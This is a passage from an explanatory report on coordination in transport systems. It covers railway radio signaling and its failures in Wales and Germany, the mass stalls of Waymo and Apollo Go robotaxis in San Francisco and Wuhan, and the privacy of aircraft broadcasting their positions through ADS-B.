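3. A screen in the cab shows the driver the authority and the maximum speed, so the line needs no trackside signals.
4. The train's own computer monitors the speed and enforces the limit.
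5. As the train moves on, it releases the track behind it, which the radio block center can then assign to another train.

The coordinator grants permission to move, and the train's onboard computer enforces it. If the train loses radio contact, the computer still has the last permission it received, and the train may continue only to the point where that permission ends. A railway can also set a time limit after which the train brakes.

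The radio block center tracks the position of every train it controls. This data is less sensitive than position data for cars, since passenger trains follow a public timetable and a train's position doesn't reveal who is on board.

### How closely trains can follow each other

Headway is the minimum time between two trains. Suppose trains are 200 meters long, travel at 20 meters per second (72 km/h) and brake at 0.8 m/s². Their braking distance is 20² / (2 × 0.8) = 250 meters. The railway adds a 50-meter safety margin and uses blocks 400 meters long.

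A train must always be able to stop before a block that another train occupies. The train ahead occupies its block until its last car has left, so the full length of the block counts:

headway = (braking distance + margin + block length + train length) / speed
= (250 + 50 + 400 + 200) / 20 = 45 seconds.

With moving blocks, each train continually reports its position by radio, and the protected stretch of track moves along with it. The next train only has to be able to stop behind the rear of the train ahead, so the block length drops out:

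headway = (250 + 50 + 200) / 20 = 25 seconds.

The track could then carry 144 trains an hour instead of 80. ETCS Level 2 normally keeps fixed blocks, so sending permission by radio doesn't by itself bring this gain. Shorter fixed blocks would bring much of it. With 100-meter blocks, the headway is 30 seconds, but each block needs its own detection equipment.

For these trains, the headway is shortest at 20 meters per second. At 40 meters per second, the braking distance rises to 1,000 meters and the headway with moving blocks rises to 31 seconds.

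### Why station stops erase much of the gain

Suppose every train stops for 30 seconds at a platform and then accelerates at 0.8 m/s². With moving blocks, the next train can start braking for the platform 25 seconds after the first one departs, because by then the first train has moved 250 meters, which is its own length plus the margin. The next train takes another 25 seconds to stop, so the headway is 30 + 25 + 25 = 80 seconds.

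With fixed blocks, suppose a block ends at the platform's far end. The first train needs about 22 seconds to leave the block. Until then, the next train has to stay at least 300 meters short of the block's entrance, so it is 700 meters from where it will stop. It covers that distance in about 48 seconds, which makes the headway 100 seconds.

| | 400-meter fixed blocks | Moving blocks | Additional trains per hour |
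| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open track | 45 s | 25 s | 80% |
| With a 30-second stop | 100 s | 80 s | 25% |

Moving blocks save 20 seconds in both cases, but on a line with stations that is a smaller part of the total. If crowds keep the doors open for a minute, the gain falls to 18%, because better signaling doesn't shorten boarding.

Figures from a real metro are of a similar size. Siemens Mobility, the supplier, reports that its radio-based control system on line 14 in Paris shortened the interval between trains by up to 20 seconds, to 85 seconds, and increased capacity by 20%. The line was already driverless before the renewal, so these figures don't isolate the effect of moving blocks. Oslo's first metro line with radio-based control opened in December 2025, and Siemens Mobility expects the technology to make a 30% increase in capacity possible there (*Oslo Metro accelerates*, 2025).

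### Moving decisions onto the train

On most metros with radio-based control, trains report their positions to a trackside computer, which calculates how far each may go. A separate interlocking controls the points. Train-centric signaling moves much of this work onto the trains. Alstom's *Urban signalling* describes one such system, Urbalis Fluence, which includes the interlocking's functions and lets trains communicate directly with each other. Alstom credits it with shorter gaps between trains and 20% less trackside equipment.

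China has developed a similar system called the train autonomous circumambulation system (TACS). Wu, who manages a Chinese company in this field, says it treats the railway as a set of resources and that trains communicate with each other about using them. A train secures a stretch of track or a set of points, passes over it and releases it. This resembles the claims that cars broadcast in VanMiddlesworth and colleagues' protocol, except that a train that receives no messages has to stop before any track it hasn't secured.

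TACS went into passenger service on Qingdao's Line 6 on April 26, 2024. The first phase has 21 stations on 30.8 kilometers of track, and its trains can run without staff on board, according to Trackopedia. Savenkova and Sotnikov report that TACS includes the interlocking and zone-control functions that trackside equipment usually performs, and they expect this to make the line more tolerant of faults. Decentralization could plausibly help when a trackside computer breaks, but it wouldn't help with a fault in the radio network, which all trains share, or a bug in the software that they presumably all run.

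Qingdao has also kept central control rooms. Data Center Dynamics reports that a network command center consolidates data from the entire line and that a line control center is available for emergencies. Someone also has to set the timetable and decide how many trains to run. Moving decisions onto the trains has taken away part of the center's power to grant permission, but the center still plans and has as much data as before.

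CGTN (2021) reported the best-known performance figure for Qingdao, a 15% increase in operating efficiency, from a test section three years before the line opened to passengers.

Line 1 of the metro in Lille, in northern France, opened in 1983 and carries 180,000 passengers a day. In 2012 Alstom won a €266 million contract for Urbalis Fluence and 27 new trains, and Lille later ordered 15 more. Railway Gazette describes the new trains as having "finally" begun to enter service. The first five of the 42 were carrying passengers by March 2026, and each holds 313 people instead of 160, according to Railway News' *Alstom Launches 52-Meter Metro Trains Doubling Lille Line 1 Capacity* (2026).

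With the new control system, intervals can fall to 66 seconds in the rush hour, according to Alstom. The old trains could already run about every 60 seconds:

| | Interval | Passengers per train | Passengers per hour and direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old trains | 60 s | 160 | 9,600 |
| New trains | 66 s | 313 | about 17,100 |

These are theoretical maximums, but they show that the increase comes from longer trains rather than closer spacing. The new control system may still have contributed, because a train twice as long takes longer to clear the platform.

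### Virtual coupling

Moving blocks assume that the train ahead could stop dead at any moment. Virtual coupling drops this assumption. Trains tell each other by radio when they brake, so the second one can begin braking almost immediately after the first. If both brake equally hard, the gap only has to cover the delay and a margin. With a delay of one second, the trains in the earlier example need a headway of

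(20 + 50 + 200) / 20 = 13.5 seconds,

a little more than half the 25 seconds with moving blocks. If the second train brakes slightly less well, at 0.7 m/s², it needs 36 meters more, and the headway rises to 15.3 seconds.

This is local autonomy in the strict sense, since the second train sets its own following distance using information the first train sends. The risk is that the first train derails or hits something and stops faster than its brakes could stop it. The second train would still stop in time with moving blocks, but with virtual coupling and a gap of 70 meters, it would hit the first train at about 64 km/h.

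Virtual coupling also helps least where railways are busiest. Two trains taking different routes at a junction have to separate first, so that the points have time to move after the first train passes. At a station, the second train has to wait for the first to leave unless the platform has room for both. Most work on the idea so far has been research and trials.

### Lost speed limits on the Cambrian lines

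Late on October 19, 2017, the radio block center for the Cambrian lines restarted itself. A train had requested a piece of track that it had already released and that was now part of another train's authority. The software restarts when it detects such a conflict, because this is safer than continuing in a situation its programmers hadn't foreseen. According to RAIB, this happened 10 to 12 times a year.

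At the time, seven temporary speed limits applied on the coastal part of the line. They all slowed trains near level crossings, where a road or path crosses the track, so that people had enough time to see a train coming and get across. The restart erased these limits from the radio block center's memory, and the computer that should have restored them didn't. The signalers' screen still showed all seven in place.

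| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| October 19, about 23:10 | The radio block center restarts, and three trains wait |
| 23:19 | Signalers allow normal service to resume |
| October 20, from 07:17 | Three trains run without the limits, and no driver reports a problem |
| 10:02 | A fourth train passes through a 30 km/h limit at about 80 km/h, and its driver then reports a fault |
| 10:11 | A technician restarts the radio block center, but the limits don't return |
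| 11:51 | After more attempts, the technician calls the supplier |
| 15:50 | Normal service resumes |

People at a crossing who can see 200 meters along the track have 24 seconds to cross ahead of a train traveling at 30 km/h, but only 9 seconds if it is traveling at 80 km/h. Nobody was hurt.

The signalers had a procedure that should have caught the problem. When the radio block center restarted, it kept its permanent speed limits but lost the temporary ones, which a separate server had to send again. European requirements for the radio block center allow about one dangerous failure in a billion hours, or 114,000 years. The server met a lower standard, so its supplier, Ansaldo STS, relied on a human check. Signalers had to compare the limits on their screen with a printed list before they clicked a button to resume service.

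On October 19 the screen matched the list, but one part of the server's program handled both the upload and the data for the screen. When that part failed, it stopped sending limits to the radio block center and stopped updating the screen, which kept showing the situation from before the restart. The failure also activated the button to resume service, which should have stayed locked. The check was meant to be independent of the upload but depended on the same component, and NATS's backup had the same weakness.

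RAIB considers a corrupted database the likely cause but couldn't confirm this because staff had deleted the database and overwritten logs while restoring service.

There were signs of the failure. An error message appeared briefly in an equipment room where nobody normally works. On the signalers' screen, the flags that mark speed limits came back all at once after the restart instead of one by one as usual, but nobody had told the signalers to watch for that.

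Drivers could also have caught the error, because they receive a weekly notice of temporary speed limits and have to report any that are missing from their display. The first three drivers didn't report the missing limits. On other British lines, drivers also see signs beside the track and hear a warning in the cab, triggered by magnets between the rails. The Cambrian lines have no such signs because the display is supposed to replace them. RAIB suggests that staff rely so heavily on the display that it may override what they remember from the notice.

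A small design change would have prevented the failure. Ansaldo STS was developing the same server for a French high-speed line, where it moved the temporary limits into memory that survives a restart so that track staff would not have to confirm them after each restart. The company could have made the same change in Wales, but it thought the signalers' check was enough. RAIB also found that either a separate data path to the screen or a program that monitored the failed component would have worked. Simon French, RAIB's chief inspector, said that digital railways need to detect when they have failed.

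After the incident, staff at first had to enter all the limits by hand and send out a test train after every restart. The control center later replaced this with a second restart, during which staff verify the upload with a separate data logger. Maintenance staff also check every day that trains are receiving the limits. RAIB asked for a technical solution that would spare signalers these checks. The rail regulator closed that recommendation in March 2024 (Stewart, 2024, *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*).

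### Two radio failures in Germany

At about 6:30 a.m. on October 8, 2022, the digital railway radio failed across northern Germany, and trains stopped. Someone had cut two fiber-optic cables, one in Berlin and one near Herne, hundreds of kilometers to the west. Service resumed gradually from about 9:30, according to *Angriff auf die Kommunikationskabel der Deutschen Bahn in NRW* (2022), a report by North Rhine-Westphalia's interior ministry.

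Most German lines still have trackside signals, so drivers could see whether the next block was free. But drivers and control centers also use the radio to warn each other of danger. Without it, a signaler who learns of an obstacle on the track may have no way to stop an approaching train. *Ist die Bahnfunkinfrastruktur in Deutschland stabil?*, a paper from VDE, Germany's association of electrical engineers, points out that a radio network failure also cuts off movement authorities on lines with ETCS Level 2.

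The disruption spread beyond the area without radio. The first effects in the state of Thuringia, farther south, appeared at about 10:30, an hour after trains had started moving again in the north, and some lasted into the evening. The Thüringer Landtag's *Sabotage an der kritischen Infrastruktur des deutschen Bahnnetzes* (2022) lists nine canceled trains there and four that ran only part of their route.

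The two cables were supposed to back each other up. Deutsche Bahn, the national railway company, blamed sabotage, and the authorities at first suspected a coordinated attack. Investigators later concluded that two copper thieves, acting independently, had damaged the same system on the same night by chance. If so, this was a rare case of a backup failing without a common cause. Two independent failures are unlikely to coincide, but a cut cable can take hours to repair, which leaves time for a second failure.

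A year later, the federal government listed additional backups among the railway's priority measures (Bundestag, *Schutz kritischer Verkehrsinfrastruktur*, 2023). On the evening of June 23, 2026, the radio failed again, this time across the whole country, although a working backup was available.

Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Bundesweite Einstellung des Schienenverkehrs durch eine GSM-R-Störung* (2026) gives the official explanation. Technicians were replacing a network switch, a device that distributes data, during planned maintenance. A software fault produced no error message, so the system never activated its backup. Staff first ruled out a cyberattack, as their rules required, and switched to the backup by hand after about 90 minutes. The backup didn't share the fault, but the mechanism for activating it was a single point of failure. The backup line for Newark's controllers had also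 failed to take over.

The rules for a complete loss of communication call for an orderly stop, with passenger trains held at platforms. The state government knew of no effects on safety. In southwestern Germany, where trains began moving again around midnight, the delays were:

| Type of train | Trains affected | Total delay | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suburban | 119 | 6,400 min | 54 min |
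| Regional | 357 | 7,197 min | 20 min |
| Freight | 137 | 13,714 min | 100 min |

A few lines kept running. AVG, a local railway company, largely maintained service on the sections covered by its own radio system. The state government concluded that Germany needs separate networks, with public mobile networks as a backup. VDE also blames the railway radio's centralized design, in which one fault at the core can stop traffic nationwide, but it objects that public networks don't cover every line and lack functions that railways need.

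VDE would rather speed up the introduction of a 5G-based successor, which is due to replace the current system by 2035. In that system, if one copy of the control software fails, another is supposed to take over without interrupting connections. The copies would share data from central databases designed to be available almost all the time. This design should help against failures like the one in 2026, but probably less if the shared data is wrong.

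### Missing and wrong instructions

When railway radio failed in Germany, trains stopped and the problem was obvious. The disruption was severe but limited to delays and cancellations. On the Cambrian lines, trains ran without the speed limits for a morning, and staff found out only because a driver reported a discrepancy. The danger from a wrong instruction grows with every train that follows it, while the service continues to look normal.

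The Cambrian restart produced both kinds of failure within minutes. While the radio block center sent no movement authorities, three trains waited briefly and were safe. Most failures of this center leave a train without a movement authority, which RAIB does not consider unsafe. The danger began when the center started sending authorities again.

Whether missing data is safe depends on what is missing. A train that receives no authority has to stop, but one that receives an authority without its temporary speed limit may run at the normal speed for the line. A safer radio block center would withhold all authorities until it had received a complete list of restrictions, even if the list was empty. The locked button was supposed to have this effect, but it depended on the program that had failed.

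A coordinator that detects an inconsistency can shut itself down so that it sends no instructions instead of wrong ones, as the Cambrian radio block center and, in 2023, NATS's flight-plan program did. But shutting down too readily causes problems of its own. On the Cambrian lines, software failures that affected trains happened more than three times as often as the reliability target allowed. The server also had to reload the speed limits at every restart. With 11 restarts a year, if one reload in a hundred failed, the limits would be lost about once every nine years.

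A shutdown also can't help when the coordinator doesn't detect its own error. Then the agents need information from another source, and a reason to use it. The Cambrian drivers had their weekly notice, but they had to remember it, and the display seemed more authoritative. A train's computer could store the week's limits and obey the lower of the stored limit and the one it receives by radio. The train would sometimes slow down for a limit that no longer applied, but it wouldn't pass a crossing at 80 km/h just because the control center had lost the limits.

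## Two stalled robotaxi fleets in San Francisco and Wuhan

A train can wait safely on the track for permission to move, but a driverless taxi that stops in a traffic lane blocks the vehicles behind it, which may include an ambulance. In San Francisco on December 20, 2025, some of Waymo's taxis stopped because they were waiting for answers from the company's remote staff. In Wuhan, China, on March 31, 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go taxis stopped in traffic, possibly because they had lost contact with a central system.

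### Cars that ask before they act

Each car run by Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, drives itself using onboard sensors and computers. In an ambiguous situation, the car can request advice from remote assistance employees, who review the situation and respond. The cars therefore rely on local autonomy nearly all the time, and the staff act as a coordinator only in unusual cases.

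Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, a rule that needs no coordinator. Sometimes, though, a car requests confirmation from remote assistance that it may go, and waits for the answer. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a Waymo blog post published in the days after the outage, explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment. The checks had worked in smaller outages, but by the end of 2025 the fleet was making tens of thousands of trips a day in California.

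A Waymo car can drive most of a trip without the staff, but once it has requested confirmation, it can't continue until they respond.

### San Francisco, December 20, 2025

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. The city advised residents to stay home. Waymo (2026) gave its account of the day in a filing of January 30 with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless taxi services:

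| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic lights fail, and for some hours the cars cross dark intersections without notable trouble |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo begins returning cars to its depots because its own facilities have power failures |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual number, and answers take longer |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up its efforts to park cars or call them back |
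| Next day | Rides resume, except where the power is still out |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that the commission's rules classify as needing outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) counts at least 63 retrievals. It appears to have mistaken stops for cars when it writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled.

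Waymo says some of the cars stopped away from dark signals because they were stuck in congestion, at a crowded merge or behind another stationary vehicle. The company also says it can't always tell whether a car needed the help it received.

According to the blog post, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, fewer than one crossing in four would have involved one. The local rule evidently worked most of the time. But the number of stops doesn't show how much delay they caused, because a two-minute stop and a two-hour stop each count once. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

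According to SFCTA, at least three of the cars directly hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage. First responders moved at least two cars themselves. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that a deputy fire chief at the hearing described a car that had entered an area it was supposed to avoid, which forced a firefighter to leave other work to deal with it.

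The city also had trouble reaching Waymo, and in one case waited almost an hour for a response. Waymo said the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed its responses on the hotline for first responders. Calls from firefighters who needed a car moved were therefore competing, at least indirectly, with requests from the cars blocking them.

### How rare questions overload the staff

A team with plenty of spare capacity can fall behind within minutes, as the following example shows. Its numbers are invented because Waymo has not disclosed how many remote staff it has per car.

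Suppose 600 cars are on the road and 20 employees answer their questions. Each question takes two and a half minutes, so the team can answer eight a minute. On an ordinary day, each car sends one question every ten hours, so the whole fleet sends one a minute, an eighth of what the team can handle.

In a blackout, each car asks one question an hour. That is still rare for any single car, but the team now receives ten questions a minute and answers eight. The backlog grows by two a minute, and the wait for a new question is

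wait = (r / s − 1) × t,

where r is the number of questions per minute, s is the number the team can answer per minute, and t is the time since the overload began. Here, every minute of overload adds 15 seconds to the wait:

| Time since the overload began | Unanswered questions | Wait for a new question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 minutes | 20 | 2.5 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 60 | 7.5 minutes |
| 55 minutes | 110 | about 14 minutes |

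The last row uses the time that passed in San Francisco between the surge in requests and the decision to suspend rides.

The formula somewhat overstates the backlog's growth because a waiting car sends no new requests. If each car requests help once per hour of driving, the backlog eventually levels off, with about 120 cars stopped at any moment, each for 15 minutes. But a stopped car can block others, which may then need help too.

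Hiring five more people would raise the team's capacity to ten questions a minute, exactly the number it receives. This would stop the backlog's steady growth, but the team would have no spare capacity to catch up after a random clump of questions. Halving the number of questions would work much better, because the team would then receive five a minute and could clear the backlog of 110 in 37 minutes.

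### Which car to help first

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, an essay for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Smith suspects that companies also manage the queue badly when they get more requests than their staff can handle. Poor sorting and assignment could make delays grow beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause.

Photos from the outage showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Smith argues that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars before others, which is difficult if the company treats each car as independent rather than as part of a larger system.

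Suppose car A is waiting at a dark signal, with B and C behind it, and all three request help. If three employees answer at the same time, the answers to B and C are useless until A has moved. Both cars may have to request help again when they reach the signal, so the jam could take five answers instead of three. An employee with a map of all the stopped cars could free A first and then clear B and C to follow. This requires a coordinator that knows the state of the whole jam, not just that of the car requesting help.

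Smith wrote before Waymo's filing and presents these explanations as speculation. He also suggests that the power failure might have cut the wireless connections, or that the cars might have rejected the staff's suggestions. Waymo's account points to the backlog instead.

Smith also objects to the stop itself. A Level 4 car can drive without a person ready to take over, at least under certain conditions, and must be able to reach a "minimal risk condition" on its own when something goes wrong. Smith has argued for years that this term needs a minimum standard. If a car pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not, he would arguably classify it as Level 3, which relies on a person to take over. By that standard, many of the stops in San Francisco did not leave the cars in a safe state, even though no car hit anything as a result of stopping too readily.

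### More context for the cars, an earlier alarm for the staff

Waymo has since made two changes to address the backlog. It can mark a region as having a blackout, which tells the cars there why the signals are dark, so they can cross more decisively and request remote assistance less often. At the hearing in March, a Waymo product director said cars in such a region wouldn't need to contact remote assistance about dark signals at all.

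The other change is an automatic alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. With the invented numbers, an alert that led Waymo to act after ten minutes instead of 55 would cut the backlog from 110 questions to 20. Early warning is especially useful because cars can keep sending questions after rides are suspended, while they drive to a depot or find a place to park.

When the coordinator marks a region, it supplies information instead of granting permission. One message replaces hundreds of separate answers, and cars that have received it no longer have to consult staff at every dark intersection. A car that had already lost its connection when the power failed would not get the message and would have to detect the blackout itself. The change also removes a safety check, because an employee may no longer be in a position to notice when a car misjudges a dark intersection.

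Waymo told the city that it had also trained its hotline staff further and set up a system for deciding which problems are most urgent. This could address Smith's point about sorting, but the company gave few details. It declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to cars or say when it would have more capacity. Without those figures, outsiders can't calculate how large a surge the staff could handle now.

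Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reports that on January 9, 2026, Waymo refused to give California's commission the number of stalled cars or a timeline, citing trade secrets. Three weeks later, it voluntarily disclosed the stops in its filing, but argued that the outage raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission's new rules to address. It also opposed a required response time for customer support, arguing that staffing needs change as a fleet grows and its cars can handle more situations without people.

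San Francisco officials want Waymo to respond faster and to stop relying on firefighters and police to move its cars. They also expect it to obey emergency geofences, electronic boundaries that keep driverless cars away from places such as a fire. The transportation authority plans to use a federal grant to develop communication protocols and emergency plans with Waymo and other agencies. Smith and Matt Wansley had called for such planning before the outage, urging companies and officials to prepare for lost communications, overwhelmed remote staff, and driverless cars blocking the road.

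### Wuhan, March 31, 2026

Police in Wuhan began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. that Apollo Go cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). In a statement early the next morning, police said they suspected a "system failure" and reported no injuries. The investigation was still under way.

The statement gave no exact number of cars. The usual figure of at least 100 comes from a traffic officer in a video, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Apollo Go had more than 1,000 cars in Wuhan, but it is unclear how many were in use that evening, so the outage may have stopped every active car or only some.

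Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang) mentions videos of other vehicles running into the backs of stopped taxis. It also includes the account of a passenger who told a reporter that his car had stopped on an elevated section of a ring road, and that a trip of about 20 minutes had taken nearly two hours. About half an hour after the stop, a recorded message in the car blamed a "network issue". The car left the main roadway only after the in-car emergency system responded. It could evidently still move, so a lost connection may not have been a good reason for it to stay in a traffic lane.

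Some passengers got help much faster than others. A passenger quoted in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reached customer service within seconds of pressing the emergency button, learned of a network fault and walked away. Another passenger pressed the button several times, but the system hung up each time, and it took more than 20 calls to reach customer service, according to *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The article attributes the stoppage to a failure of the cloud system.

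Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, thought a broken connection between the cars and the company's central system was more likely than a fault in the driving software, because so many cars had stopped at once. Analysts cited in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suggested that a cloud communication problem or a software weakness had triggered a "safe stop" in each car. Stopping would be sensible for one car with a fault, but the designers may not have considered what happens when a hundred cars stop together.

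When many cars stop at once, they also have to wait for crews to clear them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are ten crews and each takes 15 minutes to clear a car. If 100 cars break down at different times over a month, a crew is nearly always free. If all 100 stop at 9 p.m., the crews clear the last one at 11:30 p.m.

On April 2, a city transport official said the authorities would publish the results of their investigation and the company's corrections. Five months later, FintecDaily reported that Apollo Go had still not disclosed what caused the failure or what it had changed. The network fault is plausible but unconfirmed. It isn't public whether the cars stopped because they lost contact, because they received a wrong instruction or for some other reason. The remedy depends on the cause, since a backup connection would help with lost contact but could deliver a wrong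 instruction just as reliably.

Apollo Go had already had smaller failures. Several of its cars stalled in Wuhan and caused congestion in July 2024, and the service paused the following month because of a fault in its maps.

### How China's regulators responded

Apollo Go suspended its service in Wuhan the day after the failure. On April 14, China's industry, transport and public security ministries told local authorities to inspect road tests and correct any problems. Reuters' *Robotaxi Incident Prompts China to Recheck Smart Car Road Tests* (2026) links the order to the Wuhan outage.

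Later that month, Bloomberg News reported that China had stopped issuing new licenses for driverless vehicles. Reuters relayed the report but couldn't verify it. Under the freeze, companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start pilot projects or expand into new cities. They could keep operating their existing cars, and Apollo Go's competitors Pony.ai and WeRide said their services were running normally. Such a freeze limits how large the next failure can be but doesn't change how existing cars behave when they lose contact.

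*La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that China was issuing permits again by July. One permit went to Momenta, another developer of driverless cars, for tests in Shenzhen, according to *Robotaxis en Chine* (Tessier, 2026). In early August, Apollo Go became available again in three outer districts of Wuhan. In one of these districts, users could order a car but waited a long time without getting one. The company stayed out of the busy center, where a second mass stop would do the most harm.

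On August 4, China's industry ministry announced a mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles, which takes effect on July 1, 2027. Manufacturers will have to test their systems in simulations, on closed sites and on public roads, according to People's Daily Online's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). The systems must also be as safe as human drivers and have safe procedures for switching automated driving on and off, according to The Straits Times' *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

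The ministry's announcement, as both outlets report it, includes no specific fallback for a car that loses its connection, though the detailed standard may contain one. The ministry had published a draft in February, before the Wuhan failure, so the standard isn't simply a response to it.

Zhu proposed that a stranded car pull over to the roadside by itself. To do this, the car would need a stored map and enough onboard computing power to find a place to stop. On an elevated road without a shoulder, it might have to continue to the next exit. It would have to do all this without the cloud, or the fallback would fail along with the system it is meant to replace.

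China's legislature began considering a revised traffic law on August 25. The draft would make manufacturers and importers responsible for traffic violations that occur while automated driving is on, unless they can show that the system wasn't involved. Apollo Go, meanwhile, updated the risk notice in its app. Under the notice, users who order a ride accept network faults, interrupted communications, hacking and power failures as known risks.

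### Off the freeways in November 2026

In November 2026, Waymo's cars failed in the opposite way, by driving on when they should have stopped. Three entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 south of San Francisco. Another appeared to try to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the California Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars, then barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. The department described the repeated incursions as an imminent hazard because people and equipment are at work in these zones.

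The order took effect on November 11, but the public learned of it only on November 17, according to *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026). Despite that title, the order applied only to California, and Waymo chose to pause freeway rides elsewhere too. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo had offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Rides on city streets continued, as did freeway tests with trained specialists on board, according to *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (EconoTimes, 2026).

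Each car had decided for itself, yet three made the same mistake at the same closure. They presumably run the same software, in which case local autonomy gave no protection against a flaw they all shared. A car in Phoenix would probably have misjudged a similar closure, so it was reasonable to pause the whole fleet after a handful of incidents in one region.

A central order suited this problem well. It removed one type of road from the cars' routes but let them make their own decisions on all the others, so no car had to stop in traffic to obey it. It also didn't depend on anyone answering questions in real time. But this sort of control is slow. Waymo's cars had driven into construction zones on May 18, and earlier restrictions, corrective steps and a recall of nearly 4,000 cars in June had not solved the problem. The new restriction will remain until Waymo shows the department that its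 corrections work.

The freeway incidents also suggest that a car approaching a row of cones at the edge of a closure might do better to ask staff what to do, although Waymo wanted its cars to ask less and act more decisively after the blackout. Closures are few and usually unrelated, so the questions wouldn't arrive all at once, and staff could pass the answer for one closure to every car headed toward it. In a blackout, hundreds of cars ask nearly the same question within an hour, so a single message to the whole region is more useful than hundreds of individual answers.

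## What coordination reveals about aircraft, cars and drones

Removing a central coordinator doesn't necessarily make a fleet more private, though many people assume it does. Someone who values privacy might prefer robotaxis that coordinate among themselves, because a robotaxi company can see where all its cars are. But agents without a coordinator still have to learn about each other, and strangers can often pick up what they announce to their neighbors.

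### Aircraft that anyone can follow

With ADS-B, the radio system that free flight relies on, each aircraft broadcasts its position about twice a second, along with its call sign and a unique address. Michel and Strohmeier explain in *Flying in Private Mode* that the signals are unencrypted and that an affordable receiver can pick them up from up to 600 kilometers away. Volunteers pass what they receive to websites such as Flightradar24 and the OpenSky Network, which publish it in real time. In the United States, anyone can use an aircraft's address to look up its registration number, then find its owner in the public registry.

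Airline passengers lose little privacy to aircraft tracking, since airlines publish their schedules. Governments and companies with their own aircraft lose more. *The Real First Class?*, by Strohmeier, Smith and colleagues, followed 542 aircraft used by 113 governments and detected 47 public meetings and 18 non-public ones. Tracking can also serve the public. *Elon, Twitter X, and the PIA* (Strohmeier, 2023) reports that prosecutors in Geneva relied partly on tracking when they opened a money-laundering investigation into the vice president of Equatorial Guinea.

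Local authorities also use ADS-B data for purposes other than keeping aircraft apart. Some airports use it to assess aircraft fees, and lawmakers were negotiating a possible end to the practice in October (AIN, *Airports Using ADS-B Tracking To Assess Aircraft Fees Still Draws Ire*, 2026). Los Angeles County uses it to find aircraft whose owners owe property tax, which pilots are challenging (Walsh, *California Pilots Challenge Use of ADS-B Data for Aircraft Taxes*, 2026). Louisiana has restricted both uses for certain operators (Ryan, *Louisiana Governor Signs Ban on ADS-B Billing*, 2026).

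### Hiding an aircraft's identity

Since 2000, American aircraft owners have been able to ask tracking websites not to show their aircraft. The current version of this program, Limiting Aircraft Data Displayed (LADD), applies only to websites that take part. The OpenSky Network doesn't, so anyone can find the hidden aircraft by comparing it with a website that does. Some owners register their aircraft through a shell company, which hides their name but not where the aircraft goes. *Classi-Fly* (2019) describes both measures as ineffective against someone with independent receivers.

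Since March 2025, private owners have also been able to ask the FAA to withhold their names and addresses from its public websites. *Pilot Groups Press FAA On Aircraft Registry Data* (Ryan, 2026) reports that four aviation groups want the FAA to limit disclosure without waiting for each owner to ask.

A newer program, Privacy ICAO Address, began in 2020 and changes the broadcast itself. A participating aircraft broadcasts a temporary address that the public registry doesn't link to its owner. It also needs a call sign from a commercial provider. The FAA keeps the link between the temporary address and the aircraft, so the program hides the aircraft's identity from the public but not from the coordinator.

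The FAA's *ADS-B Privacy* explains that owners can request a new address 20 days after the last one. They must verify each one with a flight, and they may use it only in airspace that the United States manages. A flight from Minneapolis to Boston that crosses Canada has to use the permanent address, which reveals the aircraft's identity.

Michel and Strohmeier found 16 aircraft using the program between January and May 2020, although their summary mentions 14, and identified them. Some had kept their old call signs. For each of the others, they looked for an aircraft that had landed at an airport shortly before a temporary address first appeared there and had never flown again under its old address. They then compared flight patterns.

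An aircraft is harder to follow if others change addresses at the same airport at about the same time. If there are k similar aircraft, an observer who has nothing else to go on has a 1 in k chance of picking the right one. An aircraft that is alone gains nothing. Michel and Strohmeier simulated random flights among 100 airports, with each aircraft changing its address and call sign every 28 days:

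| Aircraft in the program | Share an observer could still follow after 150 days |
| --- | --- |
| 50 | 87.9% |
| 100 | 57.8% |
| 200 | 15.3% |
| 500 | 1.5% |

Real aircraft are easier to follow because they often fly back to where they came from and because they differ in type. With 200 aircraft of a single type, the observer could still follow 7.7% of them after 200 days. With seven recognizable types, the observer could still follow 50.3%.

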